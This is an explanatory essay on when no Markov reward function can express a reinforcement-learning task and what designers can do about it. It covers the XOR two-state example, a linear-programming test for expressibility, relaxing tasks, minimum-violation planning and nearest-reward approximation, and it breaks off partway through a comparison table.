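# What reward designers can do when no Markov reward function expresses the task

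## How a task can fail to have a Markov reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. A designer starts with a task, such as crossing a room or keeping a pole balanced, and looks for a reward that will make an agent do the task by maximising that total. Much of the field assumes that such a reward exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this assumption its usual form, the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single received number.

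The reward hypothesis leaves open what the reward may depend on. In standard practice, it depends only on the agent's current state, the action it takes and, sometimes, the next state. Such a reward is a Markov reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some quite simple tasks have no Markov reward function. A designer who faces such a task can weaken it, accept the closest Markov reward, let the reward depend on earlier events, use constraints or several rewards, or revise the reward as the agent's behaviour changes. Judging these responses requires understanding what goes wrong, and an environment with two states is enough to show most of it.

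### Environments, policies and value

An environment is a finite Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a start state s0, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Unless stated otherwise, policies are deterministic and stationary, meaning they always pick the same action in a given state. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| such policies, so four states and three actions give 81.

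The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects by following it from the start state. A reward that arrives t steps in counts for γ^t times its face value. One can split this sum into a part that the environment fixes and a part that the designer chooses. The fixed part is the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

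ρ(s, a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure, so value is linear in the reward. Letting the reward also depend on the next state doesn't help the designer, because only the reward's average over next states affects the value. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown numbers R(s, a), and a whole task is a list of such inequalities and equations. For some tasks, no choice of R(s, a) satisfies the whole list, so no Markov reward function expresses the task.

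### What counts as a task

People in reinforcement learning often define a task by its reward, which makes the question of whether every task has a reward trivial. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem with a thought experiment. Alice, the designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, the agent, sees only the learning signal she sends him. Once we specify what form Alice's task can take, we can ask whether some Markov reward would convey it to Bob.

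Abel and colleagues allow a task to take three forms. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies (SOAP), a non-empty list of deterministic policies that Alice accepts, with all others unacceptable. A policy ordering ranks policies and can be partial, so Alice may put a few at the top, mark some as disasters and leave the rest unranked. A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of N state-action pairs from the start state. With it, she can ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to get to some halfway point in under twenty.

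Defining a task only by its best policy leaves the other policies unranked. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known textbook grid, four cells by three, with one goal cell and one cell on fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that idles in the start cell from one that walks into the fire. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this matters because an agent in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, will usually not find the optimal policy. The designer has to care about how the reward ranks the mediocre policies that training might produce, so Skalse and Abate mostly treat a task as an ordering of all policies.

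A reward realises a task when the values it gives to policies or trajectories meet every requirement of the task. For a SOAP, all acceptable policies must have the same value and every other policy a lower one, so the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones. Abel and colleagues also define a looser reading, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one, but they treat the equal-value reading as canonical. For a policy ordering, the policies' values from the start state must follow the stated order. For a trajectory ordering, the trajectories' discounted N-step returns must do so.

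These definitions are deliberately narrow. They count value only from the start state and treat the discount factor as part of the environment. They also don't cover how fast an agent learns from a reward, so a reward that realises a task in this sense could still make learning very slow.

### The two-state example

In one example, an agent chooses between actions a1 and a2 in each of two states, s0 and s1, and either action moves it to the other state. The policy pi12 takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, and pi11, pi21 and pi22 are named the same way. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, so she accepts pi12 and pi21 and rejects pi11 and pi22. Abel and colleagues liken the task to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

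Set the discount factor to 0.9. The agent is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which makes the discounted number of visits to s0 equal to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.263. For s1 the figure is 0.9 times as large, about 4.737. (Together they make 10, as they should, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.) The four occupancy measures are then:

| Policy | a1 in s0 | a2 in s0 | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
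| pi11 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| pi12 | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| pi21 | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| pi22 | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

Add the rows for pi11 and pi22, and the result is 5.263, 5.263, 4.737, 4.737. Add the rows for pi12 and pi21, and the result is the same. Since value is a dot product with these rows, the following holds under every Markov reward:

V(pi11) + V(pi22) = V(pi12) + V(pi21).

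Suppose some reward realised the task. Then pi12 and pi21 would share a value v, and pi11 and pi22 would both have values below v. The left side of the identity would be less than 2v and the right side would equal 2v, a contradiction. The looser reading of acceptance fails too, because if pi12 and pi21 each had a higher value than both of the others, their total would also be higher.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a1 in s0 and 1 for a2 in s1, and 0 otherwise. The acceptable policy pi12 then earns 10, but pi21, which is also acceptable, earns 0, less than the unacceptable pi11 (5.263) and pi22 (4.737). To raise pi21 to 10 as well, she has to give a reward of 1 for each of the other two actions, and then every policy earns 10. She wants the value of an action in s1 to depend on what the agent does in s0, but a Markov reward for that action is the same whatever the agent does in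 s0.

The identity also limits policy orderings in the same environment. If pi11 is strictly best, pi22 must be strictly worst, because their values must add up to the same total as those of the other two policies. The designer can therefore choose only the top policy and the order of the middle two, so Markov rewards can express 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 strict rankings. Trajectory orderings are limited too. The return over two steps is the reward in s0 plus 0.9 times the reward in s1, so the same cancellation occurs, and no Markov reward puts the two mixed-action trajectories above the two same-action ones. Abel and colleagues use this one environment to prove that some tasks of each of the three kinds have no Markov reward.

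Abel and colleagues state that no choice of transition function or discount factor makes the task expressible. The reasoning for the transition function is short. If a1 in s0 kept the agent in s0 for good, pi12 and pi11 would tie because they would behave identically. If a2 in s0 did so, pi21 would tie with pi22 for the same reason. In all other cases, both acceptable policies visit both states, so if both are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states and all four policies tie.

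### Mixing, and states the agent never reaches

That last step follows from a general fact about optimal policies. If two optimal policies pass through the same states, then any policy that copies one of them in some of those states and the other in the rest is also optimal. So no Markov reward can express a task in which the designer accepts both original policies but rejects a mixture of them (a mixing failure).

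A DeepMind summary of the paper, also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), gives a larger example. A robot in a grid with an obstacle in the middle must go all the way round it, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same ring of cells, so if both are optimal, a step in either direction is optimal in every cell of the ring. A policy that goes clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next is then also optimal, even though it leaves the robot moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever. With eight cells in the ring, any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal makes at least 2^8 = 256 policies optimal. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

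The first example in the 2021 paper is a slightly different grid task, "always move the same direction". The designer accepts four policies (always left, always up, always right, always down), and no Markov reward ranks all four above every other policy. If she judges policies from every cell, this is a mixing failure, because all four directions would have to be optimal in every cell. The definition judges policies only from the start cell, and the task already fails there for a simpler reason. An agent that always moves right stays in one row and ends up against the wall, so what its policy prescribes in the other rows doesn't affect its value. A policy that goes right in this row and up everywhere else therefore has exactly the same value, though the designer rejects it.

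Abel and colleagues isolate this problem in another two-state environment, where the agent never reaches s1. The designer accepts only pi21. But pi21 and pi22 differ only in s1, so they have the same value under every reward, and no reward can make only one of them acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the short conference version of the paper, calls this the "steady state" case and the XOR task the "entailment" case.

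The unreached-state failure comes more from how the designer specified her task than from a limitation of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, count it among the unsatisfying conclusions that can follow from defining goals by behaviour, since the agent would have to experience outcomes that cannot occur in order to achieve its goal. The designer can easily fix it by accepting pi22 as well, which doesn't change what the agent actually does, provided she is right that s1 can't be reached. No fix this easy works for the XOR task, because the policies she would have to accept behave visibly differently from the ones she wants.

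### A program that returns a reward or shows that none exists

In a small example, one can look for a contradiction by hand. For larger ones, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm based on linear programming, the standard technique for finding the best point that satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. The algorithm takes the environment and a SOAP as input and runs as follows.

1. List the fringe: all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
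2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards R(s, a) as unknowns. Require that all acceptable policies have equal value, and that each fringe policy has a value lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the best ε is above zero, return those rewards. If not, return the answer that no Markov reward realises the task.

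An environment can have a very large number of unacceptable policies, but the program compares the acceptable ones with only a few of them. These few are the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. The comparisons are enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, a series of single-state changes can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. Suppose the constraints hold but the optimal policy is unacceptable. The path from an acceptable policy to that optimum must leave the acceptable set somewhere, and the first policy outside is on the fringe, where the constraints force a lower value. This contradicts the theorem, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must therefore enter the acceptable set from a fringe policy. The starting policy is worth no more than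 that fringe policy, which is worth less than every acceptable policy.

For the two-state task, the acceptable policies are pi12 and pi21, and the fringe is pi11 and pi22. The algorithm's constraints are V(pi12) = V(pi21), V(pi11) + ε ≤ V(pi12) and V(pi22) + ε ≤ V(pi12). Adding the two inequalities gives V(pi11) + V(pi22) + 2ε ≤ 2V(pi12). By the identity, V(pi11) + V(pi22) equals 2V(pi12), so ε can be at most zero. A reward of zero everywhere attains ε = 0, so the best margin is zero and the algorithm correctly returns that no Markov reward function expresses the task.

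For comparison, suppose the designer accepts only pi12. Rewards need a bound in practice, because doubling them all would double the margin, so suppose they must lie between −1 and 1. The program then assigns a reward of 1 to the two actions that pi12 takes and −1 to the other two. This gives pi12 a value of 10, pi11 0.526 and pi22 −0.526, and the best margin is about 9.474. The remaining policy, pi21, has a value of −10, although no constraint applies to it because it is not on the fringe.

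Similar programs handle policy orderings and trajectory orderings, with one linear constraint per comparison. For all three kinds of task, the algorithm takes polynomial time, provided the designer may use any real numbers as rewards (Theorem 4.3 of the paper). The time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task as the designer lists it, so the algorithm can still be slow if the list contains millions of policies.

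When a reward does exist, an agent can learn from it. Abel and colleagues checked this on the textbook grid with the fire, with a 35% chance at each step that the agent slips sideways. They picked two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire, used the program to design a reward, and trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, the agents quickly matched one of the two policies. Agents trained on the usual reward (+1 for the goal, −1 for the fire) came close but never quite matched either policy. Abel and colleagues add that neither reward is better and that the two convey different objectives.

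### How often tasks fail

The program decides one case at a time and does not show what the failing tasks have in common. Skalse and Abate criticize the 2021 paper for offering counterexamples but no general conditions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) has since given necessary and sufficient conditions for sets of acceptable policies. For a large class of environments, though, one can derive the answer in a few lines.

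Suppose every policy has a positive probability of reaching every state from the start state. Then a SOAP has a Markov reward exactly when the designer could define it by listing the permitted actions in each state, at least one per state, and accepting all policies that use only permitted actions.

One direction follows from a reward of 0 for each permitted action and −1 for any other. Acceptable policies earn 0. Every other policy has negative value because it has a positive probability of reaching a state where it takes a forbidden action.

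Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward form a set that can be written state by state. Since every policy reaches every state, a policy that is optimal from the start state must also be optimal from every other state; otherwise, improving it there would raise its value at the start. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes one of the best actions in each state, so the optimal policies are all the combinations of best actions.

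In the two-state example, a designer has three options in each state: permit a1, permit a2, or permit both. So 3 × 3 = 9 sets of policies have a Markov reward. The four policies form 15 non-empty sets, and the other six have none. The nine are the four single policies, the four pairs whose members differ in only one state, and the full set, which permits every policy. The six are the XOR pair, its mirror image {pi11, pi22}, and all four sets of three. Single policies always have a Markov reward, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's observation that the problem is "rather trivial" if the reward only has to make one stationary, deterministic policy optimal.

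In a larger environment, far more than six in fifteen sets fail. With four states and three actions, and every policy still reaching every state, a designer can choose any of seven non-empty sets of actions in each state. That gives 7^4 = 2,401 sets of policies that work, out of roughly 2.4 × 10^24 non-empty sets of the 81 policies. All 81 single policies work. Of the 3,240 pairs, only the 324 whose members differ in a single state work, or one in ten. Of the 85,320 sets of three, 108 work. No set of five works, because five is not a product of ones, twos and threes.

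Abel and colleagues measured the share by experiment, in environments that need not satisfy the reachability assumption. For each data point, they drew 200 random SOAPs and ran the linear program on every one. Their standard SOAP had two policies, and their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew the transition probabilities at random and then held them fixed. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the SOAP and its "spread", which measures how different the acceptable policies are from one another. To control spread, they took a reference policy and flipped a weighted coin in each state to decide whether the next policy should get a new action there.

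In nearly all settings, some SOAPs had no Markov reward, which Abel and colleagues take as evidence that failure is not limited to contrived cases. The share with a Markov reward was clearly higher when acceptable policies could differ in value than when they had to be equal in value. It was lower for larger SOAPs and for more spread-out ones, and Abel and colleagues call the effect of spread the most striking trend. They warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

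The state-by-state rule explains both trends. A bigger set has more mixtures to contain, and policies that differ in many states generate more mixtures than policies that differ in one. It is less clear how much the figures matter to a working designer, because nobody chooses tasks by drawing policies at random. A task that people can describe as a list of dos and don'ts for each state will always satisfy the rule. The tasks at risk require consistency across states, such as keeping to one direction or not doing the same thing twice, and such tasks are not unusual.

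### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 4.1 in the 2021 paper establishes that, for each of the three kinds of task, at least one environment has a task that no Markov reward realises. The XOR example proves this. The theorem does not imply that most tasks fail, or that every environment contains a failing task.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result in a stronger form, saying that "for any" finite environment there is a SOAP that no Markov reward expresses. Taken literally, this is false. In an environment with one state, a policy is a single action repeated forever, so the designer can express any SOAP by giving a reward of 0 for the acceptable actions and −1 for the others.

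The stronger wording is nearly right, however, because it holds in every finite environment with at least two states and at least two actions. If some policy never reaches some state, the designer can choose a task in which only that policy is acceptable. No reward expresses this task, because the policy ties with any policy that differs from it only in the unreached state. If every policy reaches every state, the designer can accept just two policies that differ in exactly two states. That set cannot be specified by listing the acceptable actions for each state separately, so no reward makes exactly those two policies optimal. The task has no reward under the looser reading either. If one of the two policies were not optimal, changing its action in a single state would give a better policy, and the designer has rejected every policy one change away. Abel and colleagues suspected something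 similar in 2021, writing that examples like XOR probably exist for any state and action sets with more than one member.

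## Weakening the task until a reward fits

When no Markov reward expresses a task, the designer's most direct response is to relax the task slightly until some Markov reward does express it, then train the agent on that reward. The environment keeps the same states, the agent can use Q-learning or any other standard algorithm, and the linear program can confirm that the reward expresses the relaxed task.

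### Why asking for less is often reasonable

An agent follows one policy at a time, so a designer who accepts both pi12 and pi21 will usually be content if the agent ends up with either. Abel and colleagues likewise consider a SOAP solved once the agent finds one of the good policies, and they measure its progress by how far its current policy is from the nearest good one. Realising a SOAP is more demanding because it also constrains the values of acceptable policies that the agent will never adopt.

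The alternatives also have drawbacks. Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. A reward with a single optimal policy also avoids a problem caused by ties. When two actions tie in a state, a learning algorithm picks one without regard to how it broke ties in other states. If both actions tied in both states of the two-state example, the agent could easily end up with pi11.

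### Letting acceptable policies differ in value

The mildest relaxation keeps the same set of acceptable policies but no longer requires them to have equal value. Abel and colleagues call this range realisation. A reward function achieves it if, for some ε ≥ 0, every acceptable policy has a value within ε of the optimum and every other policy has a value more than ε below it.

Abel and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that no longer requiring acceptable policies to tie helps with the two-state environment and the set {pi11, pi12, pi21}, which excludes only the policy that always takes a2. No reward makes the three acceptable policies tie above pi22, which is a mixture of pi12 and pi21. If they need not tie, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a1 in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, pi11 then earns 10, pi12 earns 5.263, pi21 earns 4.737 and pi22 earns 0. Any deterministic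 policy that earns more than 0 is acceptable, so the designer can check a trained agent by its return alone.

As the previous section showed, the XOR task remains inexpressible even when weakened, as does its mirror image {pi11, pi22}. But all four sets of three policies become expressible, since the designer can penalise the two actions of the one policy she rejects. This raises the number of expressible sets in the two-state example from 9 of 15 to 13.

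One can extend this count to somewhat larger environments. Suppose the agent visits the states in a fixed cycle whatever it does, and has two actions in each. A policy's value is then a sum with one term per state, and the acceptable policies must be exactly those whose sum exceeds some threshold. Mathematicians know sets of this kind as linear threshold functions and have counted them. Leaving out the empty set, the figures are:

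| States in the cycle | Non-empty sets of policies | Expressible with equal values | Expressible with unequal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 255 | 27 | 103 |
| 4 | 65,535 | 81 | 1,881 |

With four states, the looser reading makes 23 times as many tasks expressible, but that is still less than 3% of all tasks. Range realisation is worth trying first because it weakens the task so little, but it will not make most arbitrary sets expressible.

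The proof behind the linear program also gives a quick test for whether range realisation can work. It can work only if the designer can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The XOR pair fails this test because its policies differ in two states. However, range realisation can still be impossible when the acceptable policies pass. For example, in a cycle of three states, where pi121 is the policy that takes a1, a2 and a1 in turn, suppose the acceptable policies are pi111, pi112, pi122 and pi222. They pass because each differs from the next in one state, but V(pi111) + V(pi222) = V(pi121) + V(pi212) under every reward. Both policies on the right are unacceptable, and no reward can give them both lower values than the two on the left.

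### Keeping only some of the acceptable policies

For the XOR task, the designer has to change the list itself. She can shrink it to a subset that a reward can express, and in this environment a reward can express any single policy. If she keeps pi12, she can use the reward tried in the previous section, which gives 1 for taking a1 in s0 or a2 in s1. Under that reward, pi12 earns 10, pi11 earns 5.26, pi22 earns 4.74 and pi21 earns 0.

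An agent that maximises this reward does what the designer wanted. But pi21, which she was equally happy with, comes last. She can't fix this by choosing different reward values, because the identity makes pi21 strictly worst whenever pi12 is strictly best.

The ranking of policies below the optimal one is harmless if the agent reliably learns the optimal policy and nobody uses the reward for anything else. It matters when training stops early, because a half-trained agent can earn 5.26 with behaviour she rejects. An agent that starts with pi21 and changes its action in one state at a time must pass through pi11 or pi22 to reach pi12, so training leads it out of acceptable behaviour before bringing it back. If she uses the reward as a test score, an agent that does the task correctly by the other route scores zero. And if the environment later blocks an action, the order of the remaining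 policies determines what the agent does instead.

The robot that must go all the way round an obstacle is a less abstract example of the same pattern. Suppose the designer keeps only the clockwise route and gives a reward of 1 for each clockwise step. A robot that goes round counterclockwise gets nothing. One that steps clockwise and back forever gets 5.26, about half the maximum, though it never gets round the obstacle. This doesn't matter in practice if the robot learns the clockwise route, but it makes the reward close to useless for measuring how well different robots do the task.

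A designer who shrinks the set can also choose which policies to keep, and she can use that freedom to improve the reward in other ways. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called ExpRD. The designer starts from an existing reward, usually one that is non-zero only at a goal, and wants a new reward that speeds up learning but is non-zero in only a few states, so that people can read it. Potential-based reward shaping, the classical way to speed up learning by changing the reward, adds a bonus for moving to more promising states and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but it tends to put a reward in nearly every state. ExpRD requires only that every policy optimal under the new reward belong to the target set, the policies that were optimal under the old one, so some target policies may no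 longer be optimal.

The teacher picks one or more candidate policies from the target set and looks for a reward to fit them. The main condition is that, in every state, the candidate's action must have a higher value than each action that no target policy takes there, by at least the smallest such gap under the old reward. Among the rewards that meet this condition, ExpRD looks for one that makes good actions stand out even to an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. A greedy procedure adds states with non-zero reward one at a time until it reaches a fixed limit.

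Devidze and colleagues tested ExpRD with Q-learning and a single candidate policy. One environment was a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a goal in the corner and a 10% chance of a random action at each step. A hand-made reward, which gave +1 for optimal actions and −1 for others in five chosen cells, led agents to behave suboptimally. ExpRD corrected this using the same five cells, and did about as well with three cells that it selected itself. In another environment, the agent had to fetch a key before going to the goal. The agent failed to learn under the original reward but learned under a five-state ExpRD reward, which gave a large reward for picking up the key. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), presents ExpRD alongside a later version in which the teacher adapts the reward to the learner's current policy.

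These experiments support the idea that aiming for one good policy is enough, but they don't show that ExpRD can help when a task is inexpressible. ExpRD's target set is by construction the optimal set of a Markov reward, so a reward for the whole set already exists. ExpRD's condition would also need to change for the XOR task. In each state, one of the two acceptable policies takes a1 and the other takes a2, so every action is taken by an acceptable policy and the condition rules out nothing. A reward of zero everywhere would satisfy it and make all four policies optimal. To adapt ExpRD, the designer would have to require the candidate's action to beat every other action, including those that other acceptable policies take.

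### Accepting more policies

The designer can also enlarge the set of acceptable policies until some reward gives every policy in it equal value. If every policy reaches every state, the smallest such set consists of all policies that, in each state, take an action that some originally acceptable policy takes there. If she starts with two policies that differ in k states, the enlarged set has 2^k policies, including 2^k − 2 that she had rejected.

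For the XOR task, that means admitting every policy, so the reward can be zero everywhere and the agent learns nothing about the task. For the robot, it means admitting 256 policies, most of which never complete a circuit. Enlarging the set of acceptable policies is attractive only when the extra policies are harmless. For example, a designer who lists two routes through a warehouse may not mind if the agent switches between them where they cross.

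Adding pi11 to the XOR set and using range realisation would be a bad mistake, even though {pi11, pi12, pi21} is expressible in that sense. If pi22 is worth less than pi12 and pi21, the identity forces pi11 to be worth more than either. The only optimal policy is then pi11, which the designer had rejected and let in reluctantly, so a well-trained agent learns it.

One kind of enlargement barely weakens the task. The designer can compute each policy's occupancy measure and treat as equivalent any policies that share one, such as pi21 and pi22 in the environment where the agent never reaches s1.

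This also works for a less artificial task, "always move the same direction", the first example in the 2021 paper, if the grid is open, moves always succeed, and the designer judges policies only from the start cell. The four straight routes share only the start cell, so she can permit all four directions there, only "right" in the cells to its right, and likewise for the other three directions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others then makes every straight-line policy optimal, along with any policy that differs from one of them only in cells it never visits. An agent that leaves its straight line loses reward. This approach fails if the agent sometimes slips sideways, or if she wants it to keep to one direction from any cell it might be in.

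### Finding the demands that clash

A task can involve thousands of demands, most of them compatible, and a designer would rather drop one or two than rebuild the whole list. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues doesn't help her choose which to drop, since it returns only a symbol for failure. But the algorithm solves a linear program, and whenever that program's best margin is zero, some set of multipliers, one for each demand, combines the demands into a contradiction. Standard solvers compute these multipliers along with the answer. Demands with a multiplier of zero aren't part of the contradiction, so she can ignore them when choosing what to drop.

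The XOR task has three demands: pi12 must beat pi11, pi12 must beat pi22, and pi12 must tie with pi21. Give the first two a multiplier of 1 and the third a multiplier of −1, and add them up:

(V(pi12) − V(pi11)) + (V(pi12) − V(pi22)) − (V(pi12) − V(pi21)) = V(pi12) + V(pi21) − V(pi11) − V(pi22) = 0.

The demands would make the left side positive, which is the contradiction from the previous section. All three multipliers are non-zero, and dropping any one of the demands makes the other two satisfiable. The results are very different:

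| Demand dropped | A reward that satisfies the other two | pi11 | pi12 | pi21 | pi22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi12 ties with pi21 | 1 for a1 in s0, 1 for a2 in s1 | 5.26 | 10 | 0 | 4.74 |
| pi12 beats pi11 | 0.9 for a1 in s0, 1 for a1 in s1 | 9.47 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 0 |
| pi12 beats pi22 | 0.9 for a2 in s0, 1 for a2 in s1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9.47 |

If the designer drops the tie, she is back to keeping only pi12. If she drops either of the other demands, an unacceptable policy ranks highest. She can't see this difference from the multipliers, because they are all the same size.

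For that reason, she should always compute the optimal policy under the new reward and check it against her original list. The proof that the linear program can leave out most unacceptable policies relies on all its comparisons being in force, so it no longer applies once she removes one. A large task may also contain several overlapping contradictions. Finding the smallest number of demands to drop is then NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In practice, she can drop one demand, run the program again and see whether another contradiction appears.

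### Putting a price on violations

Choosing which demand to give up requires some measure of how bad each violation is. Robotics researchers have studied this problem as minimum-violation planning, the search for behaviour that breaks a set of conflicting requirements as little as possible. The name dates back at least to *Minimum-violation LTL planning with conflicting specifications* (2013), by Jana Tumova and colleagues, which *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) cites as a predecessor. LTL is linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about sequences of events, such as "eventually reach the dock" or "never enter the corridor". A sequence either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so planners that use LTL need a separate measure of how serious a violation is.

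One option is to ask the user which changes to the task are acceptable. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user has listed alternatives in case this is impossible, each with a penalty: 5 for bread from a local bakery, 7 for ice cream from another shop, and 12 for going without ice cream. If the supermarket is closed, getting both items from the other shops has a total penalty of 12, while getting bread from the bakery and no ice cream has a total of 17. The user has not listed going without bread, so these preferences never allow it. The scheme distinguishes replacing an item from removing it, which a count of broken requirements would not do. For users who can't easily choose such numbers, *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal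 Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) studies how to learn preferences from choices between two options at a time.

Another approach is to rank the requirements so that each overrides all those below it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to self-driving cars. Signal temporal logic is related to LTL, but it also assigns each trajectory a number, its robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies a requirement with some margin and negative when it violates the requirement. The penalty is the size of the robustness's negative part, so it is zero when the requirement is satisfied.

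In Halder and colleagues' main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks a car's lane. The car should avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority. They sort the size of each violation into a few levels and compare trajectories first on collisions, then on progress, then on lane keeping. A trajectory that passes the obstacle and returns to the lane has levels (0, 1, 1). Staying in the lane and making little progress gives (0, 5, 0), and a trajectory that collides has (1, 4, 0). Simply adding the levels would tie the collision with staying in the lane, at 5 each. Halder and colleagues instead give each requirement its own block of binary digits, which amounts to weights of 32, 4 and 1. The totals are 5, 20 and 48, in the intended order. The weights follow from the ranking and the number of levels, so nobody has to tune them. Halder and colleagues regard hand-picked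 weights as highly dependent on the scenario and "prone to misinterpretation".

The designer still has to decide how to penalize violations. The standard measure of lane keeping uses only the largest deviation, so a car that returns to its lane gets the same penalty as one that stays out. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. Two trajectories whose violations fall into the same level count as equal on that requirement, and a lower priority decides between them. Without the levels, a difference of 0.001 in a high-priority violation would outweigh any difference in lower-priority ones. But the levels can reverse the original order of two trajectories. In one test with eight requirements and five levels for each, the solution violated the second requirement more than it had to, which let it satisfy the third. Finer levels reduced such errors on average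 over 10,000 random scenarios.

In the XOR task, a ranking determines which demand to drop. A designer who ranks "no unacceptable policy is optimal" above "both acceptable policies are optimal" will give up the tie and make only pi12 or only pi21 optimal. But minimum-violation planning does not always yield a Markov reward. Robustness depends on the whole trajectory and in general can't be split into a sum of penalties for individual steps. Halder and colleagues use a planner that generates and scores complete trajectories. A reinforcement learning agent that receives its reward step by step would need some record of the past to receive the same penalties.

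### Whether relaxation hides the change

One objection is that relaxing a task changes it. The agent can do well on the reward it gets, and the training curve can look fine, without anyone noticing that the designer originally wanted something else.

But the change is explicit, because the original task and the relaxed task are both lists of policies that anyone can compare. Shrinking the XOR task to pi12 removes pi21 and adds nothing. Enlarging it adds pi11 and pi22. Range realisation keeps the list and changes only the values. A designer who writes a reward by hand for an inexpressible task also changes the task, but without knowing how, much as happened with the hand-made reward in the four-room experiment. Halder and colleagues go further and recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve each deliberate violation before the car commits it. If approval fails,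 the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

I find no flaw in this reply where the lists are short.

This comparison is less useful when the lists are long. Nobody will read through 256 robot policies, so a designer would have to describe the additions in general terms or inspect a sample. The reward also doesn't record the comparison. A reward of 1 for a1 in s0 and for a2 in s1 is the same whether the designer considered pi21 a failure or gave it up reluctantly, so anyone who takes over the reward needs the original list as well.

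## Choosing the nearest reward that exists

A designer can keep the task as it is, rather than relax it into a different one, and look for the Markov reward that comes closest to expressing it. Her original list of acceptable policies remains the standard, and she can report how far the reward falls short of it. Anyone who takes over the reward later can then compare it with other candidates.

Approximation also works when nobody can write the list down. A designer may have only scored examples, or a record of which of two behaviours people preferred. Unlike the linear program of Abel and colleagues, a fitting procedure needs no explicit list and always returns a reward, even when the best one available is useless.

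"Nearest" also has no meaning until she chooses a distance, and reasonable choices can disagree completely.

### Three distances on the two-state example

Suppose the designer sets a target value of 1 for each acceptable policy and 0 for each unacceptable one, then chooses the reward that minimizes the sum of squared errors. The targets violate the identity V(pi11) + V(pi22) = V(pi12) + V(pi21) by 2, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Squared error is smallest when the correction is the same size for all four policies, so pi11 and pi22 go up by 0.5, pi12 and pi21 go down by 0.5, and all four end up with a value of 0.5. A reward of 0.05 for every action produces these values, and it leaves the agent indifferent between the policies. Choosing a different pair of target values doesn't help, because every policy then gets the average of the pair.

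Least squares works better for some tasks. If the designer accepts only pi12, the same calculation gives a value of 0.75 to pi12, 0.25 to both pi11 and pi22, and −0.25 to pi21, so the agent learns the right policy.

A second option is to count how many pairs the reward puts in the right order, ignoring the sizes of the values. The XOR task has four pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable policy. Rearranging the identity gives V(pi12) − V(pi11) = V(pi22) − V(pi21), so a reward that correctly ranks pi12 above pi11 also incorrectly ranks pi22 above pi21. The other two pairs are linked in the same way. Every reward therefore orders at most two of the four pairs correctly, and exactly two if no pair is tied.

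The designer can also set the error to zero if every optimal policy is acceptable and to one otherwise. The single-policy reward from the previous section, which favours a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, then has zero error. The table compares this reward with two others, all scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1.

| Reward | pi11 | pi12 | pi21 | pi22 | Squared error | Pairs in order | Optimal policies all acceptable |
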